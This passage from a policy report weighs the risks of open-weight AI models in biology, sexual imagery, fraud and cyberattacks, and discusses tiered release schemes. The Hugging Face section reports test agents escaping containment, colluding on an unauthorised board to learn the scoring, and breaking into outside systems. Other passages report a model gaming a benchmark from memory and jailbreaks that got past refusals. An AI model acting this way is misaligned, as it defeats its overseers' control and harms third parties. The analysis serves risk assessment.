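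This omission matters because o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests. The remaining test, which measures how well a model finds errors in laboratory instructions, seemed especially important to the judgement that o3 was below High. Outsiders can't tell how much better a model would have to do on it for OpenAI to change that judgement. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review. METR removed a reference to an earlier draft of the study at OpenAI's request, though it says its conclusions stayed the same.

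The review also left out some ways gpt-oss could become more dangerous. For example, a biology company with more money than OpenAI's imagined attacker might retrain the model for its own research and publish the result. A criminal could then download the improved version without doing any of the retraining.

### What has changed since gpt-oss

The comparison with o3 was reassuring in August 2025, but it reveals little about the open-weight models of December 2026. On the general index that Raschka used to calculate the capability lag, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores higher than every closed model that was public before September 2026. These include o3 and ChatGPT Agent, a July 2025 system that OpenAI had already decided to treat as High in biology. The index doesn't measure biological ability, but it would be surprising if models had improved so broadly without improving in biology.

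In *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to reduce biological risks, describes an index that combines several tests of AI models' biological ability. Scores on the index have risen clearly from one generation of models to the next. SecureBio says some newer models score lower than their predecessors, but only because their developers have made them refuse risky questions.

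Closed developers have added protections in response to these improvements. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help beginners develop biological weapons. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help state programmes with moderate resources to develop weapons of mass destruction. An open-weight developer whose tests gave the same result could not rely on filters and account bans.

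Governments have tested the newer open-weight models mainly for hacking ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American study carried out before Moonshot published the model's weights, covered only cyber ability. It did not address how much a determined attacker could improve the model's ability in biology, a question OpenAI asked about gpt-oss.

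### Does AI help beginners in a real laboratory?

Models do very well on written biology questions. According to METR (2026), o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on problems from their own specialities. But a person who wants to cause harm also has to obtain materials, use equipment and notice when something has gone wrong. Researchers call this practical know-how tacit knowledge, because people learn it mostly by doing the work and find it hard to write down.

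Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI could make up for a lack of this experience. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked without human help on five tasks that imitated parts of the work that worries biosecurity experts.

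Four people with AI completed the three main tasks (5.2%), compared with five people without it (6.6%). The result is very uncertain because so few people succeeded. It is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or raising it to more than two and a half times what it was without AI.

Other measures suggest that AI helped a little. People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, though the differences could be due to chance, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 tracked stages. A later analysis of all the tasks combined estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful source, and the group with AI found it less helpful at the end than in the second week.

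The trial used models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the companies' safety filters turned off. A model without filters is roughly what people get when they download an equally capable open-weight one, so the trial is relevant to open releases. It doesn't measure the added risk of any particular release, because the trial didn't compare open and closed models.

### Was the obstacle experience or bad advice?

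Some people took the result as evidence that a lack of laboratory experience is a strong barrier. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks and found another explanation for part of it. They looked at one task that began with planning on a computer, where AI should have been most useful. The original analysis had counted 56 people with AI as choosing the right materials, but only 12 of them finished the task, so most appeared to have failed at the practical work.

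The notebooks showed that many of these people had requested both right and wrong materials, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had followed a plan that could have worked. The success rate at the practical stage may therefore have been as high as 41%, about twice what the original count implied. The models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

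Their analysis makes the trial much less reassuring about current models, but it doesn't show that those models would help beginners succeed. Some people who followed a bad plan might have failed at the practical stage anyway. Only a new trial can settle this. In GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, an organiser of the first trial says researchers should run them about every six months, and admits that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the real-world effect. Real attackers might work for years or recruit a friend with training, but most would struggle to get a fully equipped laboratory like the one the participants had.

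AI made a much bigger difference in a trial done entirely on computers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised beginners' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, an increase of about three and a half times. (The paper's figure of 4.16 times is a ratio of odds.) The exception was a virology test with long written answers, where people with and without AI did about equally well.

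These trials are more consistent than they first seem, because AI helped a lot when the whole task was on a screen and much less when people had to work with their hands. The disagreement is about how long hands-on work will remain an obstacle. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that experts rely too much on attackers' inexperience, because some kinds of misuse would require only basic laboratory skills. Their view deserves attention because they and their co-authors have about 60 years of laboratory experience between them, but it's based on judgement rather than measurement.

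Helping beginners with lab work would raise the danger by a smaller proportion than it raises their success. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters considered a human-caused outbreak twice as likely if a future trial found that AI made beginners five times as successful. One reason to expect a smaller increase in danger is that few people want to cause an outbreak, and those who do face obstacles that no laboratory trial includes.

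Beginners may also be the wrong people to study. A trained biologist already has the practical skills that the participants lacked, and could use a model to fill gaps in their knowledge. Trials with experts would be harder to run, and GovAI urges researchers to start designing them now. The evidence on biology therefore supports precaution in openly releasing the most capable models much better than it supports any particular estimate of the added risk.

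### Sexual images made without consent

The evidence against open release is much stronger for image models, which people can misuse without a laboratory. Photo editors could already put somebody's face on a naked body, and by 2020 an automated service on the messaging app Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Kapoor and colleagues explain that open image models added to the danger because somebody can fine-tune one on photographs of a particular person and share the result. People with no editing skill can then make as many images of that person as they like.

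A closed service can block such requests, though not perfectly. Many open image models run on a laptop or even a phone, so no hosting company has to be involved. Journalists and researchers have documented cases with identifiable victims. This is the clearest example of harm that would have been harder to cause if developers had kept their weights private.

An open release is also very hard to reverse. A new image model with excellent safeguards wouldn't stop anyone from using the old ones. Kapoor and colleagues therefore consider it unrealistic to prevent the spread of general image models, but think websites and police can act against models made specifically for sexual images of real people. Social media companies can also remove the pictures, and a nonprofit called Stop NCII coordinates removals across several platforms. These measures work less well in private or encrypted groups, where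 much of the material may circulate.

### Child abuse imagery

An offender can run an open model privately, without safeguards, and produce child sexual abuse images much faster than was possible before. The marginal risk depends partly on police resources, and Kapoor and colleagues point out that AI-generated images may overwhelm them. When investigators find a realistic image, they have to work out whether a real child is in danger. Each artificial image therefore takes time away from finding children who are, even if its maker never contacted a child.

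Laws against possessing and distributing such material help, and so does removing specialised models from hosting sites.

### Fraud and propaganda

Criminals also use AI for fraud. They can clone a relative's voice for a phone call, or write thousands of personal messages in languages they don't speak. Bengio and colleagues say that such misuse is well documented, along with blackmail and sexual images, but that systematic data on how common and serious these harms are remains limited. Without that data, nobody can calculate how much fraud AI has added, let alone how much depends on open weights.

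An open model gives a scammer privacy and low costs. It helps less with writing a single message, because a closed model may write the same polite request for payment without detecting the fraud. Banks and email services can stop some frauds whichever model the criminal used. Open weights probably help large-scale criminals most, since they are the ones a closed model's provider is most likely to notice.

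OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-2 in 2019 partly for fear of propaganda, though it found no strong evidence of misuse. Current models write much better. Bengio and colleagues report that, in experiments, AI-generated content can be as effective as content written by people.

A propagandist with an open model still has to get people to see the text and trust whoever posted it. A government that employs writers gains less from a model than a small group without writers, and both could use several closed models if no open one existed. To show that an open release added danger, researchers would need evidence that a campaign reached or persuaded more people because its organisers had open weights. The GPT-2 episode is a reason not to assume this, though it's weak evidence about much more capable models.

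### One family out of 37

To estimate marginal risk, a developer needs to know what people could do with its model after altering it, but few find out. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), a report published by the American research organisation RAND, proposes four standards for testing open-weight models and reviews 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four standards, and most met none.

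Paskov and colleagues argue that most existing tests were designed for closed models and miss the risks that open weights add. Their figures fit the earlier review of ten model families by Casper and colleagues, but the reviews are not fully independent because Casper worked on both.

Meeting or failing four standards for testing doesn't make a model safe or dangerous. Many of the 37 model families may be too weak to add serious risk, and expensive tests of those would be a waste. But if tests are missing for a model near the frontier, neither its developer nor its critics can quantify the harm to expect if it is released. A developer who hasn't tried altering the model can only guess that the marginal risk is low.

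### What a quiet record shows

People who defend open releases often point out that the predicted catastrophes haven't happened. This is evidence, but weaker than it sounds. Suppose that open-weight models created a 5% chance of a catastrophe every year. The chance of three years without one would still be about 86%:

0.95³ ≈ 0.86

It would take 59 quiet years to be 95% confident that the yearly chance was below 5%. Three quiet years still count against extreme predictions, because a yearly chance of 63% would have left only about a 5% chance of getting through all three. Even this assumes that the risk stays the same, and models have improved so much that a quiet 2024 is weak evidence about 2027.

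In common crimes such as fraud, people may not notice or record the model's part. Someone tricked by a cloned voice, for example, usually can't tell which model made it. A company with a closed model can search its records after a crime and report what it finds. Nobody has such records for a model that runs on a criminal's own computer, so cases involving open weights are more likely to go uncounted.

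The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a future attack using biological, chemical or computer weapons. It ends with nine predictions, which are more useful than a general warning because readers can later check them against events to judge whether the researchers understood the danger.

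### What a test score shows

A high test score doesn't prove harm either. o3 beat almost all the virologists on written questions in 2025, yet that summer people with access to leading models were no more likely to complete the laboratory work than people without it. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) introduces a review of how far such tests are from estimating real danger. A test measures one part of a long process, usually through clear questions with known answers, while an attacker has to work out what to ask and which answers to trust.

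A model with a low score may still be dangerous, because a better prompt, a search tool or further training may reveal abilities that the testers missed. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests "can show that an AI system is dangerous" but cannot show that it's safe (quoted in Zhang). He is right about safety, but his claim about danger needs a qualification, because most tests show that a model has a dangerous ability but don't measure how many people could use it to hurt someone.

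Bengio and colleagues call the resulting difficulty an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may lock in rules that don't work, while those that wait for firm evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. With open weights, the second mistake is harder to correct. A developer who waits six months for a better trial can still publish the model afterwards, though researchers and small companies lose the use of it in the meantime. Once the model is published, the developer cannot take it back, even if a trial later shows that it is dangerous.

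How well a test score predicts real harm also depends on the subject. In biology, as SecureBio points out, somebody has to obtain materials and carry out physical work, so danger is likely to increase gradually, without a single clear threshold. A model that attacks computers can find a weakness, write the code to exploit it and run that code without any physical work. A high score on a realistic hacking test is therefore much stronger evidence of what an attacker could do than a high score on a biology test.

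## Have open models spread the ability to attack computer systems?

To break into a computer, an attacker usually has to find a flaw in its software and then write an exploit, which is code or data that takes advantage of the flaw. Epoch AI treats these as separate abilities. Someone can know that a program mishandles its memory without knowing the exact input that crashes it or lets an outsider run their own code. In a company's network, the attacker then has to move from the first machine to others until they reach something valuable.

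Closed models became much better at writing exploits in April 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could build complex ones without human help, and the company gave it only to selected organisations so they could repair their software first. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the British government's simulated attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Two rival companies had made similar advances in the same month, so open-weight developers seemed likely to follow.

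### Four to seven months behind

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published its first estimate of how far behind open-weight models were. One of the two kinds of test it used is a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a web application or working out what a program does without its source code. A data analyst who knows little about security could do 18 of them, while 25 need one to three years of experience in the field, 19 need three to ten years, and eight need more than ten. A model gets five attempts at each task.

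The other test is a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines in four separate parts. The model starts with access to the network and has to work through a chain of 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens.

On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Both were further behind on the network. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it, and V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not a leading model for hacking even when new. UK AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

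CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) independently rated the model's hacking ability as similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February.

GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of the network and then got stuck. UK AISI can't tell whether the model lacked a hacking skill needed for the next step or couldn't keep a long plan going. The difference matters because other people can help with planning. A harness, the software that connects a model to tools and stores its earlier work, can make a weaker model much more effective. Aspen Digital, a programme of the US-based Aspen Institute, mentions Aisle, a security company that paired harnesses with widely available models, including open ones. Aisle says it matched or beat Mythos Preview at finding flaws in some open-source projects.

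Open-weight models were also cheaper to run, at the prices their developers advertised:

| Model | One full-length run on the network | One short task that both models in the pair always solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | about $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | about $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (closed) | about $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | $1.19 | $0.28 |

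A budget of $1,000 would pay for 11 runs with either Claude model, 21 with GLM-5.2 or 840 with V4 Pro. The lower price is a real saving on the short tasks, because the table compares only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. It matters less on the network, where V4 Pro stalled early, because 840 attempts are worth little if the model gets stuck in the same place each time.

### Kimi K3 completes the network once

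UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before its weights came out on 27 July. On average, K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones, a 32-step test, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole test in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven out of ten.

Attackers can try repeatedly, so a single success may matter more to them than the average success rate. If K3's true success rate is one in ten, 22 independent attempts would give it about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. A closed model that succeeds seven times in ten would need two attempts for about the same chance. But ten runs are too few to measure the rate well, and K3's true rate could be below 1% or above 40%.

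K3 was much less impressive on ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Models get credit for each stage they complete on the way to a full exploit. K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%, but in 41 attempts it never reached the most severe outcome, in which the attacker can run any code they choose. The most capable models reached it in an average of 20 of the 41.

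These results are compatible because The Last Ones was designed with a route through its network, while Google has spent years making V8 hard to attack. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone had given it access and told it to attack. This matters more for a school or a small clinic than for a bank.

The testers had also switched off the American models' separate safeguards to measure their full ability. The public gets those models with the safeguards on, whereas K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. A weaker open-weight model may therefore be the strongest one a criminal can use. In that case, the marginal risk of releasing it depends on closed models' safeguards as well as their abilities.

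### GLM-5.3 and the delayed weights

On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but withheld the weights for two weeks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company needed time to test and strengthen the safeguards. In the meantime, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments.

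Axios reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find flaws by letting it practise. The company's announcement described the model's cyber abilities as "emergent", which implies that they appeared without such training. In October, Moonshot instead removed security material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training.

A researcher at Concordia AI said that, as far as they knew, Z.ai was the first Chinese lab to publicly give safety as its reason for delaying the release of a model's weights. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes the researcher as calling the delay a sign that Chinese risk management is maturing. Concordia is not a neutral observer, because it has written a risk framework with Z.ai. The delay lasted two weeks, after which anyone could download GLM-5.3 under a permissive licence. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts the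 delay with the policy of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, higher than Anthropic's Fable 5. CyberGym uses known flaws, and *GLM-5.3* (2026), an analysis by the Italian software company noze, points out that it doesn't measure the ability to find new ones. The score is better evidence that the model can trigger a known flaw than that it can discover unreported ones.

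### Is GLM-5.3 as dangerous as Anthropic says?

On 29 September, Anthropic reported that in its own tests GLM-5.3 produced 50 working exploits in 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). If both models had the same number of attempts, a difference this small could easily be due to chance. In July, UK AISI had cautioned that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would match the jump that closed models made in April. On Anthropic's test, GLM-5.3 had matched that jump in under five months.

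Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, but failed against Claude models with safeguards on. They concluded that the model's release significantly increases what malicious hackers can do, though they accept that it can also help defenders.

Anthropic and Z.ai both have a reason to rate GLM-5.3's abilities highly. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with it, so it gains if customers and governments come to see open weights as dangerous. Z.ai gains if the model looks advanced. KrASIA reports that by late June, Z.ai's shares had risen more than 2,000% since their listing in January, as investors saw it closing in on the American companies. The two companies' agreement about the model's abilities is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, which makes outside tests more important.

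Outside tests support the main claim. The US government's CAISI also ranked China's GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for cyber ability, in a 17 September assessment quoted by Fasano and colleagues. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Both governments see China as a rival, which could bias their tests, but other people can download the weights and repeat them.

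Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. The model refused none and completed three at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, though GLM-5.3 trailed the leading closed models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Like GLM-5.2 in July, it seems to trail closed models by less on single tasks than on long attacks.

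Irregular also found a reason to distrust some high scores. It had planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed some of the original code from memory, which it could then compare with the altered version. This would help an attacker much less, because someone looking for an unknown flaw has no clean original to compare with. In some of these runs, the model had already found the flaw before it used its memory, so the 80% figure overstates how many successes depended on recall. Irregular has seen closed models do the same thing.

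Z.ai had made its case for the release in August, saying it had added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the trained refusals come with the weights, and Anthropic and Irregular both found them weak.

Kimi K3.1 Pro was released in early November, between four and five months after Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, and roughly matched it in UK AISI's simulated networks. So by the end of 2026, open models' lag on long attacks was near the bottom of the range UK AISI had measured in July.

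### Nobody defends the simulated network

All these networks lack the people and software that most large companies use to defend against attacks. The Last Ones has no active defenders, and a model is not penalised for setting off an alarm. A real security team might notice strange behaviour at step five and disconnect the machine.

Even mediocre monitoring would make a long attack much harder. Suppose that each step had a 5% chance of setting off an alarm that somebody acted on. The chance of completing all 32 steps without being stopped would be

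0.95³² ≈ 0.19

An attacker who always succeeded against the undefended network would then succeed in about one in five attempts against a defended one. Trying again would also be hard, because the defenders would have seen the first attempt and might have closed the route. The figure of 22 attempts for Kimi K3 applies only to a network that nobody is monitoring.

 

Simulations can also understate what open models can do. UK AISI didn't tune its setup to get the most out of the open-weight models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. The models also worked alone, whereas a skilled criminal could take over whenever the model got stuck. And many real organisations have no security team, so an undefended network is a fairly realistic test of an attack on them, except that its designers made sure there was a way through.

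Simulations cannot show how many people would use a model to attack someone, whom they would target or how much damage they would do. Answering those questions requires evidence from real attacks.

### Real attacks with open and closed models

At least one confirmed attack used an open-weight model before any of these tests. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported that hackers had sent Ukrainian officials malware that used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder to write commands for collecting files. CERT-UA linked the campaign, with moderate confidence, to the Russian group APT28. The malware sent its requests to a hosted copy of the model, so the attackers didn't use the privacy that open weights allow. They could have written such simple commands themselves, so the case is weak evidence that open weights made the attack possible.

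A second case was a false alarm. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced it had found ransomware (software that locks a victim's files and demands payment) built around OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Researchers at New York University had made the program as a prototype.

Aspen Digital describes three cases from 2026 in which attackers used AI more ambitiously than before. In May, Google stopped an attacker whose exploit for a previously unknown flaw had probably been developed with AI. In July, the security company Sysdig reported what it considered the first ransomware attack that an AI agent had carried out from start to finish. The agent rewrote its own failing code in 31 seconds. The same week, the security firm Sygnia described an intruder who used AI agents to work faster than one person could. Aspen Digital doesn't identify the model in any of these cases, so they show that AI helps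 attackers but not whether open weights help them.

Some of the best-documented attacks involved a closed model, Anthropic's Claude. Joshua Saxe, a security researcher, points out in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that Anthropic has described criminals and spies using Claude to run much of an operation. Saxe fears that criminals will now do the same with private copies of open-weight models, which no company can monitor.

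### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing unreleased models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which AI agents find and exploit flaws in software. The agents escaped from the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. According to Aspen Digital, they carried out thousands of actions between 9 and 13 July and spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without saying who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models had done it.

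METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

OpenAI had not published these models' weights or sold access to them. Keeping weights private can stop outsiders from misusing a model, but it doesn't help if the developer loses control of it during its own tests. After the incident, Anthropic checked its own records and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations three times, the earliest in April.

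But the break-in is a poor argument for publishing such models. If OpenAI's agents could break in by accident, somebody with the weights could try it on purpose. OpenAI could also stop its agents, work out what they had done and tell the victim. California sued the company over the attack in November, according to the Los Angeles Times. When a criminal runs an open-weight model on rented machines, investigators may never find out who is responsible, which would leave them with nobody to stop or sue.

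Open-weight models can also escape from tests. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) lists independent security researchers, OpenAI and Anthropic among those who have reported agents getting out of test environments and hacking outside systems. The risk of losing control therefore depends more on how capable a model is and how carefully people contain it than on who can download it.

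### The lag as preparation time

UK AISI sees the lag as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers get an open-weight model of similar ability. Anthropic used Mythos Preview this way, giving it to selected companies in April through Project Glasswing. By late May, they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. GLM-5.3's weights came out at the end of August, so these companies had a head start of almost five months.

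Finding flaws turned out to be the easy part. Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan over 1,000 open-source projects:

| Stage, as of 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws the model reported | 23,019 |
| Serious flaws that people confirmed | 1,587 |
| Serious flaws Anthropic reported to the projects | about 530 |
| Flaws the projects had repaired | 75 |

Some of the volunteers who maintain these projects asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't design fixes fast enough. The figures come from the programme's first weeks, and the projects have presumably fixed many more flaws since. But the figures suggest that adding people to write and check fixes would help more than another month of preparation.

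Repairs are slow outside open-source projects too. The US government keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, and organisations now take a median of 43 days to fix one completely, up from 32. Attackers begin exploiting a newly disclosed flaw within a day on average, according to figures that Aspen Digital cites.

With Z.ai's two-week delay, a partner that used GLM-5.3 to find a flaw on the first day and needed 43 days to repair it would still have been exposed for 29 days after the weights came out. A five-month lead would have covered the whole repair. But only organisations with access to the closed model get that lead, and a small hospital or a town council is unlikely to be among them.

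### What defenders gain from open models

For many of those smaller organisations, an open-weight model is the first strong security tool they can afford. They can search their own code without sending it to an AI company, which matters when the code contains unrepaired flaws. With GLM-5.3, Z.ai launched OpenVuln, a service that scans software for weaknesses. The company has also published a list of 2,436 flaws found in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). Cisco has released Antares, a family of small open-weight models, for verified defenders who need to search large collections of code.

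Hugging Face's staff had to rely on GLM-5.2 to investigate July's break-in because the leading closed models refused to help. Aspen Digital concludes that organisations should prepare for incidents by having a capable model that isn't subject to another company's safety rules.

Supporters of open models often compare them to Linux, the open-source operating system, whose flaws a large community finds and repairs. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) includes this argument. The argument applies better to software that open models help to repair than to the models themselves, because most Linux users want updates, while a criminal with a copy of GLM-5.3 has no reason to install a version that refuses to help.

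Using AI to search for flaws also creates work. noze cites the paper that introduced CyberGym, in which AI agents produced 759 crashes. After people checked them, these led to nine confirmed new flaws, or about 84 crashes per flaw. A company with a security team can sort through them, but a volunteer who maintains a program in the evenings may not have time. An attacker also has to sort through false leads, but can stop after finding one usable flaw, while the volunteer has to deal with all of them.

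A commentator at Lawfare argues that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as capable as Mythos 5 on their desk, and should put more effort into securing computer systems than into restricting models. That world is not here yet, since Kimi K3.1 Pro needs at least ten data-centre chips. But criminals can rent those chips, and smaller models keep improving, so strengthening defences is sound advice whether or not governments also restrict some releases. Defenders have some advantages, because they know their own systems, can test them openly and can call on far more people than most criminal groups. Aspen Digital wants the American government to help operators of power, water and other essential services use these advantages by giving them AI tools, training and people who can check the results.

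## Who should decide what is released, and on what terms?

Defences take time to build, so it matters who decides when a powerful model becomes public. At present, the developer usually decides. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), written for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, reviews the rules in Europe, the United States, China and Britain. It finds no widely adopted standard for when an advanced model is safe enough to publish. One company can therefore withhold a model it considers dangerous while another publishes a similar one after very little testing.

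### Options between publication and secrecy

| Option | What outsiders get | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Wider access in steps, with a test or waiting period before each | If the last step is publication, it only delays the risk |
| Early access for defenders | Chosen security teams use the model first | Smaller organisations miss out |
| Structured access | Chosen researchers study the model under agreed conditions | The developer usually chooses them |
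| Sandbox | Researchers run experiments on somebody else's machines without holding the weights | Whoever runs the machines can refuse an experiment |
| Vetted download | Approved institutions receive a copy | One leak gives everybody the model |
| Older or smaller model | Anyone can download a model weaker than the developer's best | It may still be dangerous |

Özcan and colleagues take the idea of vetted downloads from medical research. UK Biobank, which holds health data from British volunteers, and dbGaP, an American database of genetic studies, share records only with researchers they have approved. Doing the same with weights is riskier. Meta's LLaMA leaked about a week after the company began sharing it with researchers. Suppose that 200 institutions receive a copy, and that each has a 1% chance of leaking it within a year. The chance of at least one leak is

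1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

With ten institutions, it would be about 10%. Vetted downloads could work for a few laboratories with excellent security, but not for science as a whole.

A sandbox avoids most of this risk because the weights stay in one place. A researcher sends in an experiment, such as switching off part of the model, and gets back only the results. Lederman and Mahowald could have tested models for introspection this way if the sandbox's operator had let them. A university or a public AI laboratory would be a better host than the developer, which might not welcome an experiment that could embarrass it.

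Staged release and early access give defenders time to repair flaws, which helps only if they use it. Z.ai's two-week delay with GLM-5.3 was too short for most organisations to repair a serious flaw. A developer could instead release a model once its partners had repaired the worst flaws they found. That fits the purpose of the delay better than a fixed date, but one slow partner could hold up the release for everyone.

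Several companies that keep their best models closed already publish weaker ones. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, and xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, after releasing Grok 4. Özcan and colleagues suggest that developers who believe in openness could also help people use existing open models, instead of always releasing stronger ones.

### A harmless model and a dangerous one

A tiered scheme would tie these options to test results. Özcan and colleagues want a model's openness to depend on how safe its developer can show it to be. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues, at Concordia AI and Z.ai, proposed a more detailed version for open-weight models near the frontier. It would sort models into three zones: green for full publication, yellow for a restricted or staged release, and red for no release until the developer has reassessed the risk.

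To choose a zone, they weigh four things:

- what the model can do after a well-resourced attacker has altered it
- who could use it, from people with a published jailbreak to teams as well equipped as the developer
- where people will run it, and whether anyone there can monitor its use
- how well society could cope, for example by screening DNA orders or repairing software

They also set the limit lower for open-weight models than for closed ones, whose developers can still block requests after release.

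One hypothetical model runs on a phone and translates farming advice into Swahili. Another is a large coding model that refuses to attack computers but, after a little retraining, can break into well-defended company networks by itself.

| Step | Translation model | Coding model |
|---|---|---|
| Compare it with the best closed models | Far weaker, so a short evaluation is enough | About equal, so it needs a full set of standard tests |
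| Alter it and test it again | No dangerous ability appears | The refusals disappear and the attacks work |
| Compare it with tools people already have | Attackers gain nothing | Attackers gain more than any download has given them |
| Choose a zone | Green | Yellow or red |
| Decide | Publish the weights with documentation and a way to report problems | Yellow: offer limited access to security teams and vetted researchers. Red: suspend the release |

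The coding model's zone depends on whether it crosses a "red line", an outcome that Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory define as unacceptable in a companion framework. Özcan and colleagues would treat the model in much the same way. If it had clear scientific value, they would let approved researchers download it and let others use it in a sandbox. They accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without those models.

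The translation model is an easy case under either scheme. The coding model is harder, partly because Tse and colleagues ask for an overall judgement and give no numerical limits, so two careful evaluators could put it in different zones. It is also unclear whose ability to cope should count. A country that screens DNA orders and repairs software quickly might tolerate a model that would be dangerous elsewhere, but people in both places can download the weights. A cautious evaluator would have to consider the least prepared countries, and then very few powerful models would fall in the green zone.

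The framework's example of a staged release is Z.ai's own GLM-5.3. Tse and colleagues write that the risk remaining after publication depends largely on whether a model's safety training survives further training, and that with current methods it often doesn't. By that reasoning, Z.ai could not justify the final step by pointing to the model's weak refusals and needed other grounds, such as evidence that defenders had used the delay or that attackers already had equally good tools.

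Tse and colleagues base the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models. A release that is stronger than all of them needs the most intensive tests, an outside audit and continued monitoring, while one far behind them needs only a simplified evaluation. This keeps costs down for small developers. But the best closed models keep improving, so a model far behind them in 2028 may be more dangerous than anything available today. The red lines set a limit that doesn't move as models improve, but they work only if the simplified evaluation can detect when a model crosses one.

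### Where Europe's exemption ends

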